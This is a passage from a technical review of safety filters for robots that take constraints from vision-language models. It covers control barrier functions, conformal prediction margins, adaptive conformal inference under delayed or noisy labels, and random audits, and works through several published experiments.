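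Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether inference would fail. Excluding the situations it flagged lowered the certified limit on unsafe runs from 2.66 to 0.79 percent, but the car had to hand control to a person or a more cautious filter in about 4.7 percent of starting situations. The limit applies only to people who behave like the simulated person.

### Assumptions behind the filter's guarantee

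The enforcement entry is zero if the conditions of the CBF theorem hold, but engineers don't always check them. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, distinguishes candidate CBFs from valid ones. A candidate is any smooth function that is nonnegative only in permitted states, such as the distance to a keep-out region. It is valid only if the robot's real motors can satisfy the CBF inequality everywhere in the claimed safe set. If no one checks this condition, the safety proof is circular, because it assumes that a safe controller exists to conclude that the robot is safe.

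The check is trivial for some robots. The glass in the one-dimensional example followed velocity commands exactly, so a command of zero stopped it at once. Kim calls a system passively safe if it stays safe when the controller does nothing. In simulations with fixed obstacles, a velocity-controlled mobile robot and a velocity-controlled arm never collided, even with a naive rule that forbade only collisions at the next time step. A filter's success on such a system is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a robot with momentum.

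Kim also tested a robot that controls its acceleration, up to 5 metres per second squared. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs that ended in a collision. A higher gain means a steeper κ, which lets the robot approach obstacles faster and brake later.

| Filter | Top speed 1 m/s | 3 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 87 | 93 | 88 |
| CBF, gain 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CBF, gain 3 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
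| CBF, gain 4 | 17 | 68 | 60 |
| CBF, gain 5 | 50 | 82 | 74 |

The filter's optimisation problem became unsolvable in at most 8 percent of runs in any setting, so a developer who only looked for solver errors would have missed most of the collisions. Zero collisions at the low gains don't prove that those gains are valid either, because after 100 runs without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence.

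Moving obstacles make safety harder to guarantee even for a velocity-controlled robot, because they can hit it while it stands still. Among 20 moving obstacles, a CBF filter reduced collisions only from 19.4 to 10.8 percent of episodes. Kim suggests that several constraints can conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and that the robot can drift into danger between control steps.

A wrong assumption about how commands affect h can even make the filter inactive. The CBF inequality restricts a command only if that command affects ḣ, the rate at which h changes. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2026) point out in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* that designers usually assume commands affect h in the same way in every state. Where this is false, the filter can let large, unsafe commands through.

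### Constraints that appear too late

The CBF theorem assumes that the robot starts inside the safe set. A VLM can break this assumption by naming a hazard only once the glass is already above it. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) notes that in automated driving, no controller can guarantee safety if obstacles may appear directly in front of the car. A proof must therefore assume some minimum warning, and the developer has to check that the VLM provides it.

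If the robot moves at speed v, can brake at rate b, and receives the constraint τ seconds after taking the image, the hazard must be at least

d = vτ + v²/(2b)

away when the robot takes the image. With v = 0.4 metres per second, b = 1 metre per second squared and τ = 2 seconds, d is 88 centimetres, and 80 of those are due to the delay. If hazards can come into view only 30 centimetres away, the glass may move at no more than about 0.14 metres per second. A hazard that the VLM names correctly but too late belongs in the extraction entry of the budget.

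If a constraint appears when the glass is already 5 centimetres inside the forbidden region, h is −0.05. With κ(h) = 2h, the inequality requires the glass to retreat at 0.1 metres per second or faster. That limits the time above the keyboard, but the jolt may spill the water. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) uses a more lenient filter, which aims only to keep h from falling further. This makes it easier to find an acceptable command, but the robot may stay inside the region.

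### Margins that leave no way out

Wider margins make it more likely that each region covers its hazard, but they can also make enforcement fail. Suppose the arm is holding a glass 8 centimetres wide in a 24-centimetre gap between a laptop and a phone. With a margin of 8 centimetres around each device, the glass just fits. With 9 centimetres it doesn't, so one constraint pushes the glass left and the other pushes it right. No command satisfies both, and the CBF theorem no longer applies. If the software penalises violations instead of forbidding them, it returns a command that breaks at least one constraint.

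The developer therefore has to check how the grounding entry affects enforcement before choosing it. Kushwaha and Biron suggest computing, before deployment, the ratio of the largest change in h that the motors can produce in one control step to the margin. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. One of their tasks failed at 0.91, but another worked at 1.38.

A robot can also get stuck even though acceptable commands exist. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* analyses states in which the filter's correction exactly cancels the controller's push towards the goal, leaving the robot safe but unable to finish its task.

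### When the filter's model is wrong

A filter has to predict how each command will change h. Kushwaha and Biron trained controllers for simulated drones, a pole balanced on a cart, and other robots, using filters whose models of motion came from recorded data. They added a margin that covered the model's prediction error in about 95 percent of steps under the controller that produced the recordings. Under the newly trained controllers, it covered the error in as few as 3 percent of steps on the drones.

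The recordings contained little independent variation in the motor commands, so the model couldn't separate the effect of a command from that of the state that prompted it. It learned an effect with the wrong sign for one of a drone's four motors. Larger random variations in the commands raised median coverage to between 88 and 96 percent on the drone tasks. Recalibrating the margin on the new controller's data also restored coverage, but this was a poor substitute for a better model because the margin grew 5 to 13 times, and the motors were then too weak to enforce the altitude limits reliably.

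Kushwaha and Biron also tested complete episodes, a method that requires no assumption about the model's accuracy. They fixed each controller and tried six margins from largest to smallest, each in 300 new episodes. A margin passed if at most eight episodes were unsafe, which shows with 95 percent confidence that the risk of an unsafe episode is below 5 percent. They stopped at the first failure and kept the last margin that passed.

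Of 80 controllers, 68 passed, and none of those exceeded the 5 percent limit in 200 further episodes. Ten of the other 12 failed at the largest margin because it made the constraints impossible to satisfy at the same time, so the smaller margins were never tested. All ten passed when the researchers tried the margins in a different order.

A test like this can supply the enforcement entry, but only for the constraints in the filter and the tested conditions. When the researchers made a simulated drone 5 percent heavier, it broke its altitude limit in every episode of the three-dimensional tasks. A far more accurate model of the original drone didn't help, because the extra weight had used up half the thrust available for corrections.

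### From predicted paths to a safety filter

*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) was an early attempt to combine the two kinds of guarantee. One neural network predicts where other moving agents will go, and conformal prediction adds a margin around each predicted position. A second network learns to follow the robot's original controller while staying outside those margins. In 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents, collisions fell from 49 to 10.

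The guarantee was weaker than this result might suggest. The researchers divided an allowed error rate of 1 percent over 80 time steps, which gives 0.0125 percent per step and requires at least 7,999 calibration trajectories. They used 1,000, so their formula would have given infinite margins. The filter had also learned the constraints through penalties in training, which did not guarantee that it would satisfy them in a new situation. Kim calls such methods "safety-informed" rather than safe.

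Predictive Semantic Safety (PSS), the method of Kim and colleagues, addresses both weaknesses. It also handles hazards that don't exist yet, such as a loose ceiling fixture that may fall into a robot's path. A VLM with 9 billion parameters uses a short video clip to estimate the interval in which the fixture will detach. The software selects up to 17 times from that interval and calculates the fixture's fall for each. For a stack of boxes or a row of dominoes, the VLM predicts the objects' future positions directly.

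The nonconformity score for a whole trajectory is the largest position error over all listed objects, observation times and future times, with each error divided by its typical size σ. One threshold q̂ therefore covers them all, with no need to divide the error rate. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and an allowed error rate of 5 percent, q̂ is the 951st smallest score. The region for each object is a disc with radius

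r + d + q̂σ,

where r is the size of the object and d is the spread of its predicted positions. Suppose these three terms are 20, 10 and 15 centimetres. The robot in the experiments has a radius of about 40 centimetres and keeps a clearance of 5, so its centre must stay 90 centimetres from the predicted position.

The filter avoids dead ends by always keeping a backup manoeuvre available, in this case braking. Let ξ be the clearance that would remain at some future time if the robot started to brake now. The filter accepts a command only if

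dξ/dt ≥ −κ(ξ)

for every future time it checks. While the robot is braking as planned, ξ doesn't change, so the left side is zero. The right side is zero or negative whenever ξ is at least zero, so braking always satisfies these constraints if it was safe to begin with. A similar condition requires the manoeuvre to end in a state where the robot can remain safe. Constraints for fixed obstacles come on top and could still conflict with braking.

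New predictions can also arrive too late, so the software accepts one only if the backup manoeuvre is still safe under the new prediction. Otherwise it keeps the old prediction for as long as that remains valid. After that, it switches to an emergency response that has no guarantee. It never treats a missing prediction as a sign that the path is clear.

### One episode apart

Kim and colleagues tested PSS on a simulated four-legged robot in scenes with falling fixtures, collapsing stacks and toppling dominoes. They ran each of five methods on 30 physical cases with five starting positions per case, for a total of 150 episodes per method.

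| Method | Safe episodes out of 150 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF with current obstacle positions | 30 | 20.0% |
| OmniVLA, a learned navigation model without a filter | 56 | 37.3% |
| Backup filter with current obstacle positions | 65 | 43.3% |
| PSS without the conformal margin | 148 | 98.7% |
| PSS | 149 | 99.3% |

In one run with the ceiling fixture, PSS started to brake 2.9 seconds before the fixture came loose. With prediction switched off, the robot kept walking and the fixture hit it.

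Nearly all the improvement came from predicting the event. The conformal margin changed the outcome of one episode, which could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 3,500 independent episodes per method, and these 150 episodes came from only 30 physical cases.

The margin probably made little difference because the regions already included the object's size, the spread of predictions and a fixed clearance. In the example above, the robot would still keep 75 centimetres away without the margin. Kushwaha and Biron found a similar pattern. Their best drone controllers were near a limit in at most 3 percent of steps and passed the test with no margin. Simulated walking and running robots, which spent 69 to 99 percent of steps near their speed limit, needed larger margins. A conformal margin should matter more for a glass that must pass close to a laptop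 than for a robot that can stop well short of a falling lamp.

Without the conformal margin, however, PSS has no coverage guarantee. The benchmark didn't test coverage, because it counted collisions rather than how often the regions contained the objects. Standing still also counted as safe, so the 99.3 percent doesn't show how often the robot reached its goal.

The 5 percent bound covers only part of the budget. The list of objects is fixed in advance, so a hazard missing from it counts under the budget's extraction entry. PSS assumes that objects don't react to the robot, so the bound doesn't cover a stack that the robot knocks over. The filter treats the robot as a point with limited acceleration, and the legs may not follow the filter's commands exactly.

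The bound also applies only at the listed times. For stacks and dominoes, these are half a second apart, so an object that moves at up to 2 metres per second can be 50 centimetres from its position at the nearest listed time. A developer could cover the times in between by adding the object's top speed times half the interval to the radius. With predictions every 0.1 seconds, this would add 10 centimetres.

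### Constraints in a learned latent space

Some constraints, such as not scattering sweets across part of a table, are hard to draw as a region. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot an image of the unwanted result instead. A network called a world model predicts how a compressed version of the camera image will change after each action, and the system compares these predictions with the user's image. A second network, the value function, estimates how closely the scene will come to resemble the unwanted image even if the robot does its best to avoid it. If the estimated similarity is too high, a learned fallback controller takes over.

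Conformal prediction sets the threshold for "too similar". The calibration uses only pairs of images that people would judge to show the same failure, so at least a fraction 1 − α of such pairs count as similar. This bound covers the grounding step, but the filter applies the threshold to the value function, which has its own errors. These errors are assumed to be small.

The difference showed in a simulated driving task, where the researchers calibrated the similarity measure for 99.5 percent coverage, but the fallback controller kept the car safe in only 92.4 percent of runs from starting positions where safety was possible. When a real robot arm swept sweets across a table, fewer than 2 percent of recorded states were closer to the unwanted result than allowed. The method assumes that the user's image resembles those in the world model's training data.

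Tabbara and colleagues condition a similar filter on a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box", and use a fixed safety margin without conformal calibration. In a simulated task of moving a block past obstacles, the filter reduced collisions from 76 to 46 percent of episodes and task success from 100 to 40 percent. When the filter received the exact positions of all objects instead of camera images, the collision rate was still 46 percent. Poor vision therefore can't explain most of these collisions, and calibrating perception would do little to prevent them.

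The researchers also tested whether VLMs could label unsafe states for training such filters. The best of the eleven VLMs, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4 percent of failures, so the researchers trained the filters on exact distances from the simulator instead.

### Letting learned estimates only rank the options

A developer can also keep learned estimates out of the enforcement step. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a learned model scores up to 16 candidate movements by their progress and risk. A fixed set of checks then removes every movement that would cause a collision, exceed a joint limit or leave too little room to stop. The robot carries out the best-scoring movement that remains. If none remains, it tries to stop, then to back up, then to replan, and finally asks a person to take over.

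The learned model can only reorder the permitted movements, so its errors can't weaken the checks. This matters because the model missed 14 percent of collisions in the test data, although the developers had chosen a threshold at which it missed 10 percent in the validation data. In 600 simulated episodes per method, adding the learned ranking raised task success by 7 percentage points over the checks alone.

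When a VLM infers the constraints, this design protects only the enforcement step, because its checks can't catch a hazard missing from the robot's map of obstacles and forbidden regions.

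## Can the bound be kept current after deployment when true labels are scarce?

The robot can adjust its threshold to changes in the kitchen only if it learns which of its answers were wrong, and it can rarely learn this from its own experience. If it carries the glass around the laptop, it never finds out whether the detour was necessary. If it overlooks the laptop and no water spills, the trip looks like a success. An alarm for distribution shift can detect that something has changed, but not which answers were wrong.

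The standard method for updating a threshold during operation comes from problems such as forecasting share prices, where the next day's price shows whether the forecast was right.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate with a working rate that changes after every answer:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − err)

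Here α is the target error rate, err is 1 if the last prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. In this method, called adaptive conformal inference (ACI), the robot computes its threshold from α_now, so its prediction sets grow after a miss and shrink slightly after a success.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. If evening glare causes three misses in a row, the threshold from the laptop example's 99 calibration scores changes as follows.

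| Scene | Working error rate | Threshold | Lowest confidence kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.82 | 0.18 | miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.92 | 0.08 | miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.98 | 0.02 | miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | infinite | 0 | success |

The robot keeps every answer from scene 4 to scene 12, and the threshold returns to 0.98 in scene 13. After 18 more successes, the working rate is 0.1 again. The rule has worked as intended, but the robot may already have carried water over three laptops.

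The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. When the working rate is below 0, the robot keeps every answer and can't miss, so the rate rises. When it is above 1, the robot keeps no answers and must miss, so the rate falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up T updates gives

average error rate − α = (α_first − α_last)/(γT),

and so

|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α_first, 1 − α_first) + γ)/(γT).

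This guarantee holds however the scenes change. With γ = 0.05, a starting rate of 0.1 and 1,000 answers, the bound is 0.95/50, or 0.019, so between 8.1 and 11.9 percent of the sets miss. The upper limit is tighter, because the working rate never falls below −0.05. The miss rate can therefore exceed the target by at most 0.15/50, or 0.3 percentage points. In an episode of 20 queries, the same calculation allows up to five misses.

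ACI also prevents the robot from doing much better than its target. A robot with an excellent VLM would still miss about 10 percent of the time, because every success shrinks the sets slightly. A developer can prevent this by capping the working rate at α, which preserves the upper limit on the miss rate.

The error rate is averaged over all scenes, so a robot that misses every hazard can still have an error rate below its target, and ACI then makes it less cautious. Hazards therefore need their own working rate, which only labelled hazards can update. If one scene in 20 contains a hazard, collecting 1,000 scenes with hazards takes about 20,000 scenes in total.

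A larger step size makes the threshold follow changes faster but also less stable. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices. ACI kept its coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed. With that step size, the excess after 1,000 answers can be 2.1 percentage points instead of 0.3.

### CoSMO: learning hazards from a delayed expert

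*CoSMO*, which a group from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute presented in late 2026, applies ACI to a robot searching an unfamiliar home. A small model on the robot interprets the camera images, and a stronger "expert" model or a person supplies labels a little later. The labels come from looking at the objects, so the robot doesn't need to collide with an obstacle to learn that it was there.

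The robot divides the floor into 10-centimetre cells and stores an image embedding for each occupied one. It keeps a dictionary of hazard labels, each with a text embedding and a required clearance. A label's nonconformity score for a cell is the distance between their embeddings. Each cell's prediction set contains every label whose score is within the current threshold, and the robot keeps the largest clearance any of them requires. For calibration, a step's score is the largest score among the correct labels of all cells within 60 centimetres, so one threshold covers all of those cells.

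The dictionary starts empty. When the expert names a new hazard, the software adds its embedding and clearance and never removes them. Distance scores suit a growing dictionary because adding an entry doesn't change the old scores. When the researchers instead used probabilities that sum to 1, with a fixed threshold, coverage fell from 100 percent to 0 percent as the dictionary grew from one label to four.

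They tested six conditions on 2,195 simulated search tasks. Five kinds of object counted as hazards, with clearance zones ranging from 20 centimetres for a television to 50 centimetres for a table. Entering a zone counted as a semantic collision and ended the episode.

| Condition | Semantic collisions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric obstacle avoidance only | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Most likely label, no calibration | 13.1% | 18.4% |
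| 50 cm around every detected obstacle | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| CoSMO, empty dictionary at the start | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| CoSMO, full dictionary at the start | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| CoSMO, with a detector as the expert | 10.5% | 16.5% |

CoSMO had 61.6 percent fewer collisions than geometric avoidance, but most of that improvement came from recognising objects rather than from calibration. Calibration reduced collisions by a further 3.3 percentage points but also reduced task completion by 4.6 points.

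The uniform 50-centimetre clearance had the fewest collisions. It applies the same margin whatever the label, although in this test it also started with an empty dictionary and had to discover the hazards along the way. It had only about 20 fewer episodes with collisions than CoSMO, which could be chance, but it completed over 100 fewer tasks because wide margins close off doorways and corridors. No hazard required more than 50 centimetres, so wrong labels can't explain the 8.9 percent of episodes that still ended in a collision, and better calibration could not have prevented them. Undetected obstacles are a more likely cause.

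In a smaller test with 330 episodes, the coverage target hardly affected the collision rate. Targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent gave rates of 9.1, 9.4, 10.0 and 8.2 percent. If missed labels had caused most of the collisions, the 20 percent target should have led to a much higher collision rate.

The researchers also ran 30 trials in which a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot searched two indoor scenes for a chair among hazards that included a cat, a teddy bear and comic-book heroes. The most likely label was correct for only 58 percent of obstacles, while the prediction sets contained the correct label for about 91 percent. Even so, the robot completed only 14 trials, and five ended in a semantic collision. The 95 percent confidence interval for the semantic collision rate is 6 to 35 percent.

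### Where CoSMO's guarantee stops

The guarantee begins only once the dictionary contains every nearby hazard. The ACI proof assumes that misses are impossible when the working rate is negative, because the prediction set then includes every label. But if the dictionary lacks the right label, even a set of every known label misses it, and the working rate can fall without limit as misses continue. The same thing happens when a VLM is asked an open question and never proposes the right constraint.

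If a cell's prediction set is empty, CoSMO adds no clearance and only avoids hitting the object. The objects that are hardest to identify can therefore get the smallest margin. Fallback clearances of 20 and 50 centimetres brought no consistent improvement in simulation, where at most two collisions per test occurred before the robot had discovered the hazard. The simulation covered only five categories of common furniture, so this result is weak evidence about rare hazards. A fallback also can't help when an unknown hazard resembles a known object, because the set is then wrong but not empty.

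Late labels also weaken the guarantee. CoSMO's error bound stays at the 0.019 calculated above, whatever the delay, because the software compares each old score with the *current* threshold. Suppose the robot passes a television with a score of 0.25 while the threshold is 0.20. The set it used is wrong, but if the threshold has risen to 0.26 by the time the label arrives, the software records a success. The bound therefore doesn't limit how many of the sets the robot used were wrong.

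*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) bounds the errors of the sets actually used. If labels arrive τ steps late, its method behaves like τ separate copies of ACI, each receiving one in every τ labels. With the same settings, the bound is τ × 0.019, or 19 percentage points for a ten-step delay.

CoSMO gives a separate bound for the sets in use. Their long-run average miss rate differs from the target by at most τΔ + ε, where τ is the delay in steps, Δ limits how much the score distribution changes per step, and ε accounts for dependence between steps. With Δ = 0.001 and a delay of 100 steps, the first term alone is 10 percentage points. Δ and ε are unknown in a new building. In simulation, delays of up to 100 steps had no clear effect on collisions, though coverage fluctuated more.

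The effect of a delay depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. A label that arrives ten queries late is still useful if glare on the screen lasts for 50 queries, but not if a shadow passes in five. In their simulations, this ratio predicted performance well when errors drifted gradually and less well when their size varied or conditions switched abruptly. Delay can also make the threshold overshoot, according to *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026), because the system makes several more predictions before a correction takes effect. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends the theory to labels that arrive within a fixed number of rounds or never.

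The expert may also be wrong. With the detector Grounding DINO as the expert, collisions rose only from 9.8 to 10.5 percent in the main test. In the smaller test with an 80 percent target, they rose from 8.2 to 13.0 percent. That is slightly above the 12.4 percent without calibration, although the researchers write that this version did better. The difference between 13.0 and 12.4 percent is only two episodes, but it is not evidence that calibration with this expert helped.

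The researchers also report that the measured error rate settled at 10 percent with either expert. ACI brings the error rate measured against any labels, even wrong ones, to its target, so this result is not evidence that the detector's labels are good.

### Making severe violations count for more

ACI reacts in the same way to a drop of water on a cookbook and a kettle tipping over a child. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace err in the update with

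err × (1 + βc),

where c measures the severity of the violation from 0 to 1 and β sets how much severity counts. They prove that in the long run the robot violates its constraint in at most a share α of steps, and that the average severity over all steps is at most α/β. With α = 0.1 and β = 100, these limits are 10 percent and 0.001.

With γ = 0.01, a harmless miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, and a violation with severity 0.05 lowers it by 0.059. The worst possible violation lowers the rate from 0.1 to about −0.91. Since each success adds only 0.001, the robot then uses its largest margin for about 900 steps. The proof assumes the controller can always find a command that respects the margin, for example by braking. On a crowded counter, the arm could stand still for all 900 steps.

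The researchers tested the method on four simulated control problems. The table shows results for MountainCar, in which the task rewards a car in a valley for speeding, but the car must stay within position and speed limits. Lower task scores are better.

| Method | α | Steps with a violation | Average severity | Task score (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACI | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
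| Cost-aware ACI | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard ACI | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

At the same α, cost-aware ACI was much safer than standard ACI. But standard ACI with α = 0.01 beat cost-aware ACI with α = 0.1 on all three measures, so lowering α in standard ACI would have worked at least as well here. Each result comes from a single run of 10,000 steps.

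The car could measure every violation itself because its limits were known. A robot that has overlooked the laptop doesn't detect the violation, so it has no severity to enter into the formula.

### Substitutes for true labels

| Source of labels | Typical bias | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Overlooks some of the same hazards | More misses than the target |
| Human interventions | People label only what they notice or mind | Too many or too few misses |
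| Near-misses and accidents | Harmless misses go unrecorded | Far more misses than the target |
| Random audits | Little, if the auditor can see the hazard | Slow learning |

Random labelling errors usually make a robot too cautious. Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, analyse the case in which each label has a probability ν of being replaced by a random one of K answers. In the long run, the true miss rate then falls below α by

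ν/(1 − ν) × (1 − α − average set size/K).

With four answers, sets of two on average, ν = 0.15 and α = 0.1, the gap is 7.1 percentage points, so the robot's sets miss the true answer only 2.9 percent of the time. This extra coverage comes from larger sets. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, the same amount of noise produced sets averaging 171 labels. A correction that uses the known noise rate cut the average to 13 and brought coverage close to its target.

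Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, similarly argue that ordinary conformal prediction still covers the true answer unless someone designs the noise to defeat it. A stronger model's errors can have a similar effect unintentionally, because that model may overlook the same hazards as the robot's own model. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that, without assumptions about the noise, the prediction sets can be too large or too small.

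Suppose the expert notices a share d of the robot's misses and never reports a false one. ACI holds the *recorded* miss rate at α, so the true rate is α/d. In the earlier example of two VLMs with correlated errors, the second caught 42 percent of the first one's misses. If the expert noticed the same share, a recorded rate of 10 percent would mean a true rate of 24 percent.

Accidents are even less informative. If only one in 50 of the laptops the robot overlooks gets wet, and the robot counts every dry trip as a success, it can miss every hazard and still record an error rate of 2 percent. ACI would then keep making it less cautious. Near-misses, such as a person snatching the laptop away, are more frequent but also undercount missed hazards.

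People who step in supply better labels, but only occasionally. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, correct for the missing labels by dividing each update by p, the probability that the robot would get a label at that moment. If labels arrive for one query in ten, each counts ten times as much. In a test on share prices with p = 0.1, this kept coverage near its target when the step size was small, but large steps made the prediction intervals much wider. They also tested the method on a robot arm learning to wipe a surface. When the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, the arm's uncertainty grew and it asked for more help than an arm that relied on disagreement among several models.

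The correction works if p depends on the scene but not on whether the robot is wrong. However, people usually step in because something looks wrong. Suppose they label half of all misses and 5 percent of successes, and the developer assumes the same p for both. ACI then lowers the true miss rate to 1.1 percent but causes many needless detours. If people mostly complain about detours, labeling 20 percent of successes but only 5 percent of misses, the true miss rate rises to 31 percent.

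Feedback is selective in a different way when a person picks the correct constraint from the robot's list. If the correct one isn't on the list and the person says so, the robot learns that it missed a constraint but not which one. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) shows that long-run coverage is still achievable with such feedback. Its method treats the choice of threshold as a bandit problem, using the feedback to learn which candidate works best. The method still has to learn about every miss, so it doesn't help with hazards that nobody notices.

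### Random audits

A developer can avoid most of this bias by choosing at random which scenes a person labels, so that the choice doesn't depend on whether the robot was right. The labeler can work from stored photos, so nobody has to perform a hazardous action, such as carrying water over a laptop, to check whether the robot would have done it. The labeler will still miss hazards that the camera didn't capture.

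*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) shows that audits alone are enough to maintain long-run coverage. In each round, the algorithm either produces a prediction set or runs an audit by asking for the label, so it never checks a set it has used. It uses each label to work out how every possible threshold would have done in that round, then shifts towards the better ones.

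The recommended share of rounds to audit is 1/T^(1/3) for T rounds, which is 10 percent of 1,000 rounds or 1 percent of a million. The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. With 11 candidate thresholds, the theorem allows average coverage to fall short of the chosen level by up to 41 percentage points over 1,000 rounds and 4.1 points over a million, counting each audited round as a miss. These are worst-case limits, and actual coverage can be higher. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing which rounds to audit more cleverly can't improve the worst case, although it may help in practice.

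Audits can also help correct for errors in a stronger model's labels. If audits show that the model detects 42 percent of the robot's misses, the developer can aim for a recorded miss rate of 4.2 percent to keep the true rate near 10 percent. But the audits must find enough misses to estimate the model's detection rate. If 5 percent of scenes contain a hazard and the robot misses a tenth of those hazards, only one scene in 200 contains a miss. Finding 30 misses would take about 6,000 audits, or 17 hours of work at ten seconds per photo, and the estimate would still be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.
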